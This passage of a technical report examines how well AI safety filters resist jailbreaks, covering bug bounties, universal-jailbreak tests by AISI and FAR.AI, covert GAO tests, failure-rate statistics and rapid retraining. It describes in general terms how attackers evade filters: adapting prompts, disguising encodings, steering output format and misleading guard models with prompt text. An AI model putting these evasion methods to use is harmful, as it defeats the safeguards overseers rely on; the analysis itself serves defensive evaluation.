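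But some of the partial successes were less serious than their scores indicated, because the red-teamers had found the grading easier to beat than the filter. In many of the best-scoring reports, they had asked for something vaguer and more innocent than the target question, or had obtained very long answers that happened to mention many of the rubric's keywords. Sharma and colleagues read some of these answers and judged them less useful to an attacker than an unguarded model's.

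### An automated test and a public challenge

Anthropic then built less restrictive classifiers, aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested them automatically. Sharma and colleagues combined known and newly invented jailbreak techniques into thousands of prompts and discarded any that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. The guarded model refused more than 95% of 5,681 held-out attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%.

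These classifiers blocked very little ordinary traffic, so this system was much closer to a usable product than the one in the bounty. But the test was easier in that attackers could not adapt their prompts to the new classifiers. The team also used its jailbreak dataset to choose the blocking thresholds, which may have improved the result a little.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes a public demonstration in February 2025 with eight levels, all about chemical weapons, which Anthropic planned to keep open until 10 February. Participants aimed to pass every level with a single, universal jailbreak. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that one participant had passed all eight levels, after participants had together sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported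 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's research, four of the 339 active participants had passed all eight levels by the end of the challenge, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak.

The total effort was similar to the bounty's, so something else must explain the different outcome. The challenge had more participants and different questions. If Anthropic used its newer classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, the filter also refused far less often. Luck could have played a part too, since one inventive person was enough to change the result from none to one.

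### The 2026 comparison of four systems

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on each of the four designs that Anthropic developed after the prototype, which ranged from separate input and output filters to the probe-based system. Each bounty had eight questions, and the team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them at the half-score standard. The nine best reports from the 2025 bounty would have met or nearly met this threshold. Because the campaigns differed in size, the team compared vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

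The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, assuming that the number of vulnerabilities follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a constant rate. For a count of 13, for example, the interval for the long-run average is 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing these bounds by 695, the number of queries in thousands, gives 0.010 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

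| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

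The newest system has the lowest rate, a little over a quarter of the oldest system's. But all four intervals overlap heavily, and the newest system's interval includes the measured rate of every other system. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The data therefore can't show that the newest system is safer than the oldest, and they provide almost no evidence about how the three newer systems rank.

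Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equally safe. The three newer designs are exchange classifiers, which judge the answer together with the prompt. Combined, they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.008 per thousand, less than half the rate for separate filters. If the old and new designs were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the new designs' favour about 4% or 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that exchange classifiers help, as there is good reason to expect. It would be more convincing if someone had planned the comparison before seeing the results.

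All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they clearly aren't. A red-teamer who finds a promising approach will send hundreds of variations on it, and may report one discovery as several vulnerabilities. If four people found all 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system, the evidence is closer to four independent events than to 13, and the interval should be much wider.

The campaigns also differed in ways unrelated to the filters. The filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 (twice) and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two most recent systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The sample questions and larger reward should have made red-teamers more effective, so the newer systems may have faced a harder test. But the new questions could have been easier or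 harder than the old ones, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the other differences.

Even the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. The newest system received about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every half minute, so some participants were probably running scripts. A script that runs for a minute adds more to the count than a person who thinks for an hour before sending one careful prompt. Cunningham and colleagues also counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes.

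Hours are an alternative measure, but they have problems too. Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system answered all eight questions at the half-score standard, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one such attack succeeded against the single exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The only high-risk attack on the newest system took 30 hours and did not answer every question. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest vulnerability in every other system took less time to find. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a lone discovery, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

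No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage cascade to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. These jailbreaks are stronger evidence than anything in the table, because a single one proves that a universal jailbreak exists. They also show that the bounty did not attract, or did not sufficiently reward, the people most able to break the system.

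### What specialists find

AISI's own specialists test companies' safeguards by posing as attackers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says they had found universal jailbreaks for every system tested by December 2025. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

Some systems took much longer to break than others. AISI compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in about 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, which then succeeded in 98% of attempts. Breaking the later model took more than seven hours, over forty times the effort, and required a new technique, which succeeded in 89% of attempts. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

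This comparison doesn't establish a trend of fortyfold improvements every six months, because AISI chose two models from among many, did not name them, and measured effort in the subject that companies defend best. In its other comparisons, the time needed to break a model varied widely by subject and by model. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. Among recent models from different companies, one took 30 minutes to break for biological misuse, while another took many times longer. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. Resistance seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

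A few specialists can find more in seven hours than a mixed group of bounty participants finds in thousands. A company that reports only the total hours leaves out a more important number, how long its best attackers needed to succeed.

More recent tests by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found the same unevenness. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. In July 2026, the team tried the attacks on small samples of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, and dropped the weaker attacks. They then tested the rest on 72 requests in each subject and counted an attack as universal if it worked on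 at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal. The expert had not tuned the attacks to any particular model and mostly used techniques that usually work, so much of the expert's knowledge is probably available to other attackers. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

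These counts are probably too low. Three automated graders had to agree that an attack had worked, and in a check against human labels they missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. With those error rates, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured rate of 75%, so an attack that worked 90% of the time would usually not have counted as universal. The 98% figure is rough because the graders' error rates varied between subjects and models. The graders also didn't check whether the instructions in an answer were correct.

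The zeros for Claude and GPT apply only to attacks written in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search for weaknesses by repeatedly testing a live system, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026, researchers including several from AISI published an automated attack of this type in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*.

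Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model, and none were on the newer one. In every other subject, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more, so a company that tested only biology would have seen a clear improvement and missed the lack of one elsewhere.

### From attackers' effort to an estimate of risk

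If a campaign finds that a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours, a company still has to decide whether that is enough to release the model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* frames this as choosing what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues propose a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

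Their method begins with a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many harmful requests that person had fulfilled after each hour of work. The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards that are awkward to test at the same time, such as account bans, since red-teamers who keep losing their accounts can't do much testing. Instead of banning red-teamers during the main test, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.

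The next step is to estimate how many attackers would put up with the extra work. Let A be the number of attempts per year, H the average harm from a successful one, and g(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. Let p(t) be the probability that an attempt has succeeded after time t. The expected harm per year is

$$R = A\,H \int_0^\infty p(t)\,g(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates R for a world without the AI model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

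The red-team results enter through p(t). Say an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q useful requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes a further E(r) days, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker who evades the safeguards makes the same progress, but more slowly. If a weapon needs 100 answers and the attacker can use five a day, the work takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, it takes 60. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and a fifth of the attackers who finish the work succeed. If half of the attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the unguarded model would lead to 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 successful attack a year, and the guarded model to 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2. If 0.05 attacks a year would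 have succeeded without any AI, the guarded model adds 0.15.

In this model, a universal jailbreak matters because it moves nearly all of the attacker's effort to the beginning, whereas without one every new question takes additional time and E(r) keeps growing. If finding the jailbreak takes 30 hours, or about four working days, the whole attempt takes about 24 days instead of 60. Someone who downloads it from a forum needs even less time.

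Clymer and colleagues require the developer to respond quickly. They simulated a sudden universal jailbreak and found that, with their example numbers, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level. A developer that could fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would have time to spare. That margin exists only because the simulated attackers need weeks or months to do harm, so the method doesn't work for harms that an attacker can cause within a few days.

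The calculation's inputs are its weak part, because nobody knows how many people a year attempt such attacks or how long they would persist, so the developer has to ask experts to guess. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. One is that safeguards affect attackers only by slowing them down. In practice, some people might give up after their first ban, while others would switch to a less protected model. The calculation is still useful because a company using it must state what it believes about attackers, and critics can then change a number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

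### Covert tests of whole products

In spring 2026, GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, including targets, locations, timing and methods. Two helped with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two with an attack on the electrical grid. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable.

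Each product took less than 12 hours to produce its plan. In every case GAO's prompts triggered safeguards such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension, but GAO got past them with common techniques. The information wasn't new, but GAO concluded that the products had assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

GAO's tests are valuable because it used the products much as a customer would. A company's own campaign may test a special version of the system and miss faults in the one customers use. But one success per product isn't enough to estimate how often each one fails. Readers also can't use the results to rank the products, because GAO identifies them only as platforms A to D and they produced different kinds of plan.

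The results also do not contradict Anthropic's findings about its classifiers, because the policy those classifiers enforce does not cover plans to attack the electrical grid.

A test run with only a customer's access can't show which layer was at fault. The filter may have misjudged the content, not been running, or had no rule against it, and the tester sees the same result in each case. The right fix depends on the cause, since retraining a classifier won't help if the text never reached it.

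A developer can measure how much each layer contributes by running the same attacks with different layers switched on. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random tenth of the prompts from their 2025 bounty. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this to about 14%, adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past safety training and the input filter.

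The starting figure was only 16% because many red-teamers had watered down their questions to avoid the filters, so even a fully cooperative model often gave them nothing harmful. The prompts were also aimed at the complete system, and people attacking only the output filter would have written different ones. Outside testers could do the same analysis if companies gave them each filter's score for every attempt or let them switch the layers off one at a time.

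## Why passing a set of test prompts does not cover the prompts left out

A benchmark for filters is usually a fixed list of prompts. Testers run each prompt once or a few times and report the share on which the filter failed. That share is a fair estimate for prompts of the same kinds in the same proportions, but ordinary users send a different mix and attackers look for whatever gets through. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft's testers might find a prompt that draws out something harmful and still not know how often it or similar prompts would do so, why it worked, or which other prompts would work. Testers learn even less about untried prompts from a prompt that draws out nothing harmful.

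### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs n prompts and no forbidden output reaches the user. Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the chance that a prompt from the same source would end in failure. If the trials are independent, a clean test has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

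By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million similar attempts. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but they often aren't, because testers write many prompts from a few ideas. If 1,000 prompts are small variations on 20 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 20 trials and the bound is about 14%.

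The rule also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as the prompts in the test. Let D be the distribution of prompts in the test, D′ the distribution in use, and f(x) the chance that prompt x ends in failure. If no prompt is more than M times as common in use as in the test, then, with 95% confidence after a clean test,

$$\sum_x D'(x)\,f(x) \;\le\; M \sum_x D(x)\,f(x) \;\lesssim\; \frac{3M}{n}$$

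If the mix of prompts in use matches the test exactly, M is 1 and the rule of three is unchanged. If prompts in some language make up 0.1% of the test and 10% of use, M is at least 100, and the bound after 1,000 trials with no failures rises from 0.3% to at least 30%.

M can be enormous for an attacker who has found one working prompt and sends only that prompt. If the test had a one-in-a-million chance of drawing that prompt on each trial, M is a million and the bound is far above 100%, so it rules out nothing. The test result is correct for the prompts it sampled, but it doesn't apply to prompts chosen because they fail. A bigger test from the same source doesn't help much, since ten times as many prompts offset only a tenfold increase in M.

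### Retries

Even a low failure rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A test of 1,000 prompts that finds no failures can't rule out the rate in the middle row. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed.

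In practice, tries are rarely independent, because some prompts never work however often someone repeats them. Suppose half of an attacker's candidate prompts have a 2% chance of working per try and the other half have no chance. The average is 1%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because half the time the chosen prompt cannot work.

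An attacker who changes the prompt after each block can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because each block is a clue about what the filter detects. The company can lower the attacker's chances by limiting k, the number of tries. If it closes an account after ten blocked tries, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has about a 10% chance of getting through before having to open another account.

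### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer who has seen no failures may want to know whether to expect the first after ten thousand prompts or ten million. The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to make a forecast in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

They start from the elicitation probability of a prompt, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal almost every time may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and a tester can measure this by sampling many answers. A test in which nothing went wrong can therefore still contain useful information, because some prompts came closer to failure than others. The forecast has four steps:

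1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. This gives the score that about one prompt in n should exceed.

Solving for that score and converting it back into a probability gives

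$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The slope a is negative because high scores are rarer than low ones. The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the details of the original distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the line is nearly straight at the high end. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting a Gumbel distribution here, then check whether the forecasts come true.

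In practice, the method assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt. Suppose p is 0.01% for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, p will be about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

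Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, a set up to 900 times as large as the sample. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model being tested would write one particular harmful sentence.

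The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a system look safer than it is.

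Other forecasts were more accurate. When the team predicted how common prompts above a given danger level would be, they were off by a factor of about six on average. In a smaller and more realistic trial, they sampled at least 100 complete answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. A developer can use forecasts this accurate to see that failures are likely at scale, but not to certify that failures will stay below an exact rate.

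All these experiments measured the behaviour of models, so applying the method to a filter is an inference, although a natural one. For a complete system, the corresponding quantity is the chance that a prompt draws out a forbidden answer and the filter misses it, which is h(x)(1 − c(x)) in the earlier notation for prompt-level coverage. One difficulty is that a tester would need thousands of samples per prompt to measure a rate of 0.1%. The probability of a given sentence can be read directly from a model, but a filter that only blocks or passes doesn't output a probability.

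The tail could also have a different shape. A filter with a sharp threshold might block every answer to most prompts but almost no answers to a few others, leaving no gradual rise for the line to follow. Someone would have to check the forecasts against real filter failures before relying on them.

The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. It addresses rare failures that appear because there are so many prompts, but not changes in the kinds of prompts people send.

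### Fixed prompts against adapted prompts

The effect of changing the prompts is easiest to see when testers try the same filters with and without attacks. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,432 prompts for image generators, in 14 categories including pornography, violence, illegal activity and copyright infringement. It contains only prompts that produced the intended risky content in trials with two image generators.

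The comparison used 50 prompts from each category, 700 in all, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several filters. It then used five published attack methods to rewrite the same prompts. Each result is a risk ratio, the share of prompts that led to a risky picture despite the filter.

| Filter | What it inspects | Original prompts | Under five attack methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Prompt | 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
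| Text classifier | Prompt | 0.19 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| NSFW image classifier | Picture | 0.67 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| Q16 image classifier | Picture | 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| All four together | Both | 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.25 |

On the original prompts, the keyword list was by far the best single filter. Under the attack that worked best against it, it let through nearly two thirds of the prompts and did worse than the text classifier did under any attack. Someone who chose a filter by its results on the original prompts would have picked the keyword list, which a determined user could easily get around.

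The list scored well partly because Zhang and colleagues had drawn its keywords from the benchmark's own prompts. The fixed test therefore mostly measured how well the list matched words its makers had already seen there. This is a common risk with public benchmarks, because developers can use them for training as well as testing.

With all four filters on, one of the 700 original prompts led to a risky picture. Alone, that result would put the failure rate on similar prompts below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. The strongest attack method, starting from the same prompts, raised the failure rate to 25%. Even without attacks, the same filters had a risk ratio of 0.089 on the full benchmark, and the keyword list had 0.119. A random sample of 700 should not differ that much from the full set, so something besides chance must have differed between the two tests. The safest comparison is therefore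 between the two columns of the table, which start from the same prompts.

The image classifiers' averages rise less, by at most 0.12, but this understates how much the attacks affect the NSFW classifier. It detects little except pornography and was already letting through most pictures in the other categories, so its average had little room to rise. For explicit pornography, its risk ratio was 0.14 on the original prompts and between 0.16 and 0.58 under attack. For borderline pornography, it rose from 0.06 to between 0.16 and 0.64. These figures are rough, with 50 prompts in each category, but the largest rise for explicit pornography, from seven prompts to 29, is far too large to be chance.

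This classifier never receives the prompt, so the rewritten prompts must have gotten past it mainly by changing the pictures. Attack methods that search through many versions of a prompt also benefit from extra tries. The smaller increases for Q16 are less certain because the model that judged the pictures was about 92% accurate on risky ones, and its errors could account for some of the difference.

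Text filters show a similar drop. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 100 unsafe prompts in plain English, and it blocked 72 of them. When they disguised the same prompts with three kinds of attack that were absent from its training, it blocked 50 with the first, 20 with the second and 12 with the third.

Those numbers are for a filter that reads prompts, and they may overstate the danger. A disguise that hides a request from the filter can also hide it from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that small models often can't understand the more advanced encodings, and a model that can't understand a request can't usefully answer it. If the model does understand the request and answers in plain English, an output filter receives ordinary harmful text, however strange the prompt was.

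### Why an output filter might not need to cover prompts

The best reply to this section's argument is that an output filter only has to recognise a poison recipe, not the countless ways of asking for one. It should therefore cope with unfamiliar prompts better than an input filter can.

The reply can be made exact for a filter that reads only the answer. For a given prompt x, the chance that the filter blocks a forbidden answer is

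$$c(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x,\ y \text{ forbidden}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,t(y) \ge \tau\,]$$

The last factor is 1 if the filter blocks answer y and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt appears only in the first factor, which describes the forbidden answers that the prompt tends to produce. If every prompt produced the same mix of forbidden answers, c(x) would be the same for every prompt. The worst case would then equal the average, and a test on any set of prompts would give the right result for every other prompt too. If the filter blocked every forbidden answer, c(x) would be 1 for every prompt, however much the answers varied.

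In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) separate a defence into a definition of forbidden output and a method of enforcing it. To test enforcement alone, they chose a definition nobody could dispute, which forbids any output containing the word "purple". They then tried to stop three small language models from writing the word.

After training to avoid the word, the best versions of the models did so on all 285 ordinary test questions. Under an attack that searched for text to add to the questions, those versions avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. The team then trained the models further on examples of this attack, and they avoided the word on every new example. But the retrained models avoided it only 0% to 8.7% of the time when the team ran the search again against them.

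Defences that checked or altered the prompt did little better. When added to the trained models, they all scored 100% on ordinary questions, and most scored close to 100% against the original attack. After Kim and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence, the scores were between 0% and 37.5%. By contrast, a filter that searches the output for "purple" applies the definition of a forbidden answer directly, so it needs no training examples and stops every forbidden answer, whatever the prompt.

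Few real policies have such a definition. A filter for weapons instructions relies on a classifier's approximation of what counts as dangerous, and an attacker can aim for dangerous answers that the classifier misses. The approximation can also be too broad. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier for judging answers as an output filter on SQuAD, a set of ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers.

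They also show how a test can hide a bad definition. One benchmark measures toxic language with an automated scoring tool. When they used the same tool as the output filter, measured toxicity fell from as much as 92% to zero for all five models they tested. The same tool was both filtering the outputs and scoring them, so any toxic language it failed to recognize went uncounted.

The reply works best for plain outputs. Someone who stumbles on graphic material isn't trying to shape the answer, and many jailbreaks aim only to overcome the model's refusal, leaving the answer in ordinary prose. The output filter then gets much the same text whichever prompt led to it. Anthropic's test, which switched on its layers one at a time, is consistent with this account. The output filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the earlier layers.

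But a prompt can also control the form of the output. Users routinely choose an answer's language, length, style and level of detail, and each choice changes the text the filter must judge. Suppose a filter catches 99% of forbidden answers in ordinary prose and 60% in some unusual format. If one test prompt in 1,000 asks for that format, measured coverage is just under 99%. If an attacker always asks for it, the filter catches only 60% of the forbidden answers, and the attacker has about a 78% chance of getting at least one through in three independent tries. The pornography results above show the same problem with pictures, and users can go further by asking the model to disguise its answer.

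Exchange classifiers read the prompt as well as the output, which gives the attacker a second way to influence the score. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) found that text in a prompt could mislead the guard model, because the guard was itself a language model and tended to follow instructions. Anthropic's bounties provided modest evidence that exchange classifiers do better overall, so reading the prompt is probably worth the added risk.

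Output filters should therefore generalise better over the wording of requests. Testers still have to cover the range of outputs, but outputs vary less than prompts unless someone is deliberately varying them. If 1,000 rewordings of a question all lead to similar answers, they are a weak test of an output filter. A tester would learn more from fewer questions with answers in many different forms.

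### Retraining on observed attacks

If no test can cover every prompt in advance, a developer can at least close gaps quickly as attackers reveal them. Peng and colleagues measured how much a filter can learn from very few examples:

1. They took six known jailbreak strategies and gave the defender one successful attack from each.
2. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at a range of other harmful requests.
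3. The team fine-tuned an input filter, Llama Guard 2, on the attacks, the imitations and harmless prompts.
4. They adjusted its threshold so that it refused about as often as before.
5. They tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on altered versions of those strategies that it had not met.

Averaged over three language models, attack success fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the altered versions. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. Without them, about 12% of attacks of both kinds still succeeded after retraining, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

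These are large gains from one example per strategy, and they show that a filter can learn something general about an attack. But the test was easier than real use because the researchers fixed the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could try variations on the retrained filter until one worked. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 30% to 2%, an attacker who makes 35 independent tries still has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Imitating forbidden answers instead of attack prompts might work for an output filter, but the experiment tested only an input filter.

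Companies now retrain filters this way in live products. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor, where two of them work. Its 1.7-billion-parameter guard model can check both prompts and answers. For each threat, language models write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless, and the system concentrates training on the kind of mistake the current guard makes most often.

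An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In its first two months, from April 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The old process could handle only three or four a month. This is strong evidence that retraining can be fast, but an updated guard that meets the company's own standard for release may still fail when people attack it.

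Each update starts with at least 30 examples of the threat. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. To find new kinds of harmful content, the system also searches live traffic for groups of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in the training data, and staff then review these groups.

Other systems also update only after an attack appears. Yang and colleagues built one that detects unusual prompts automatically and retrains on them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. But Ming and colleagues point out that it can't learn from a harmful prompt that looks ordinary. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that periodically searches for new research papers on jailbreaks and adds summaries of their methods to its reference material.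 Those summaries can't include methods that haven't been published.

Faster retraining can't stop the forbidden answers attackers get before a company notices a jailbreak. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads on a forum and yields 50 forbidden answers a day. If the company takes five days to notice and 14 to retrain, attackers get 950 answers. Retraining in one day would cut this to 300, but even instant retraining would leave 250. Only earlier detection can reduce that number further, for example through bounties that encourage people to report a jailbreak before others exploit it.

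Whether 250 answers are tolerable depends on the harm they could do. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers and the company can step in partway. Rapid response is a poor main defence if a single answer could cause serious harm.

Rapid response also favours discreet attackers. Someone who finds a jailbreak, tells nobody and uses it only a few times may never produce the 30 similar conversations that would attract attention at Sangfor. The developer also has to recognise a successful attack after the filter has missed it, which Peng and colleagues assume is possible with slower checks or human review. If the later check uses the same definition of harm as the filter, both are likely to miss the same answers, which will then never reach the training data.

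## Filters facing outputs unlike their training data

An output filter can work on a new prompt if the answer resembles its training examples. It is less reliable when the answer is unfamiliar, perhaps because it is in another language, takes the form of a story or comes from a newer image generator. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a filter was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. This shift can happen without an attacker, and it is easy to overlook because a filter may give unfamiliar harmful material a low harm score with high confidence.

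### How a filter learns the wrong difference

Training rewards a classifier for separating harmful examples from harmless ones, whichever features it uses. If the harmful examples also share a style or a source, the classifier can rely on that instead of the harm. Let h be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, let s be 1 for an answer in a particular style and 0 otherwise, and suppose the classifier's score is

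$$p = \sigma(-2 + a\,h + b\,s)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability, and a and b are learned weights. If every harmful training example has the style and no harmless one does, h and s are always equal, so only the sum a + b affects the results. The weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give harmful training examples a score of 0.88 and harmless ones 0.12. But a harmful answer without the style would score 0.88 with the first pair of weights, 0.5 with the second and 0.12 with the third. A classifier with the third pair has learned only the style, and more test examples from the same source would never reveal it.

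Majhi and colleagues found that classifiers that screen prompts by counting words and short runs of characters can miss most attacks from sources outside their training data. Their vocabulary comes from the training data, so a word that never appeared there adds nothing to the score, and an attack in new words is scored only on its ordinary words. The classifiers caught 94% to 96% of attacks when the training and test prompts came from the same nine collections, but only 6% to 27% when they were trained on four of the collections and tested on the other five.

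Majhi and colleagues report that 72.2% of the unfamiliar attacks (2,307 of 3,196) scored low enough to count as clearly benign. This is probably an overestimate. A second model, which received only prompts with scores near the middle, caught 397 of these 2,307 attacks, so those 397 can't have scored that low. Without them, the share is about 60%.

The larger language models in the study struggled instead with altered spelling. When the team used it to disguise familiar prompts, the best word-count classifier had an F1 of 0.948, while a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, had 0.687. On the unseen collections, Gemma-2B did better, with 0.795 compared with 0.412 for the word-count classifier. A good result on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

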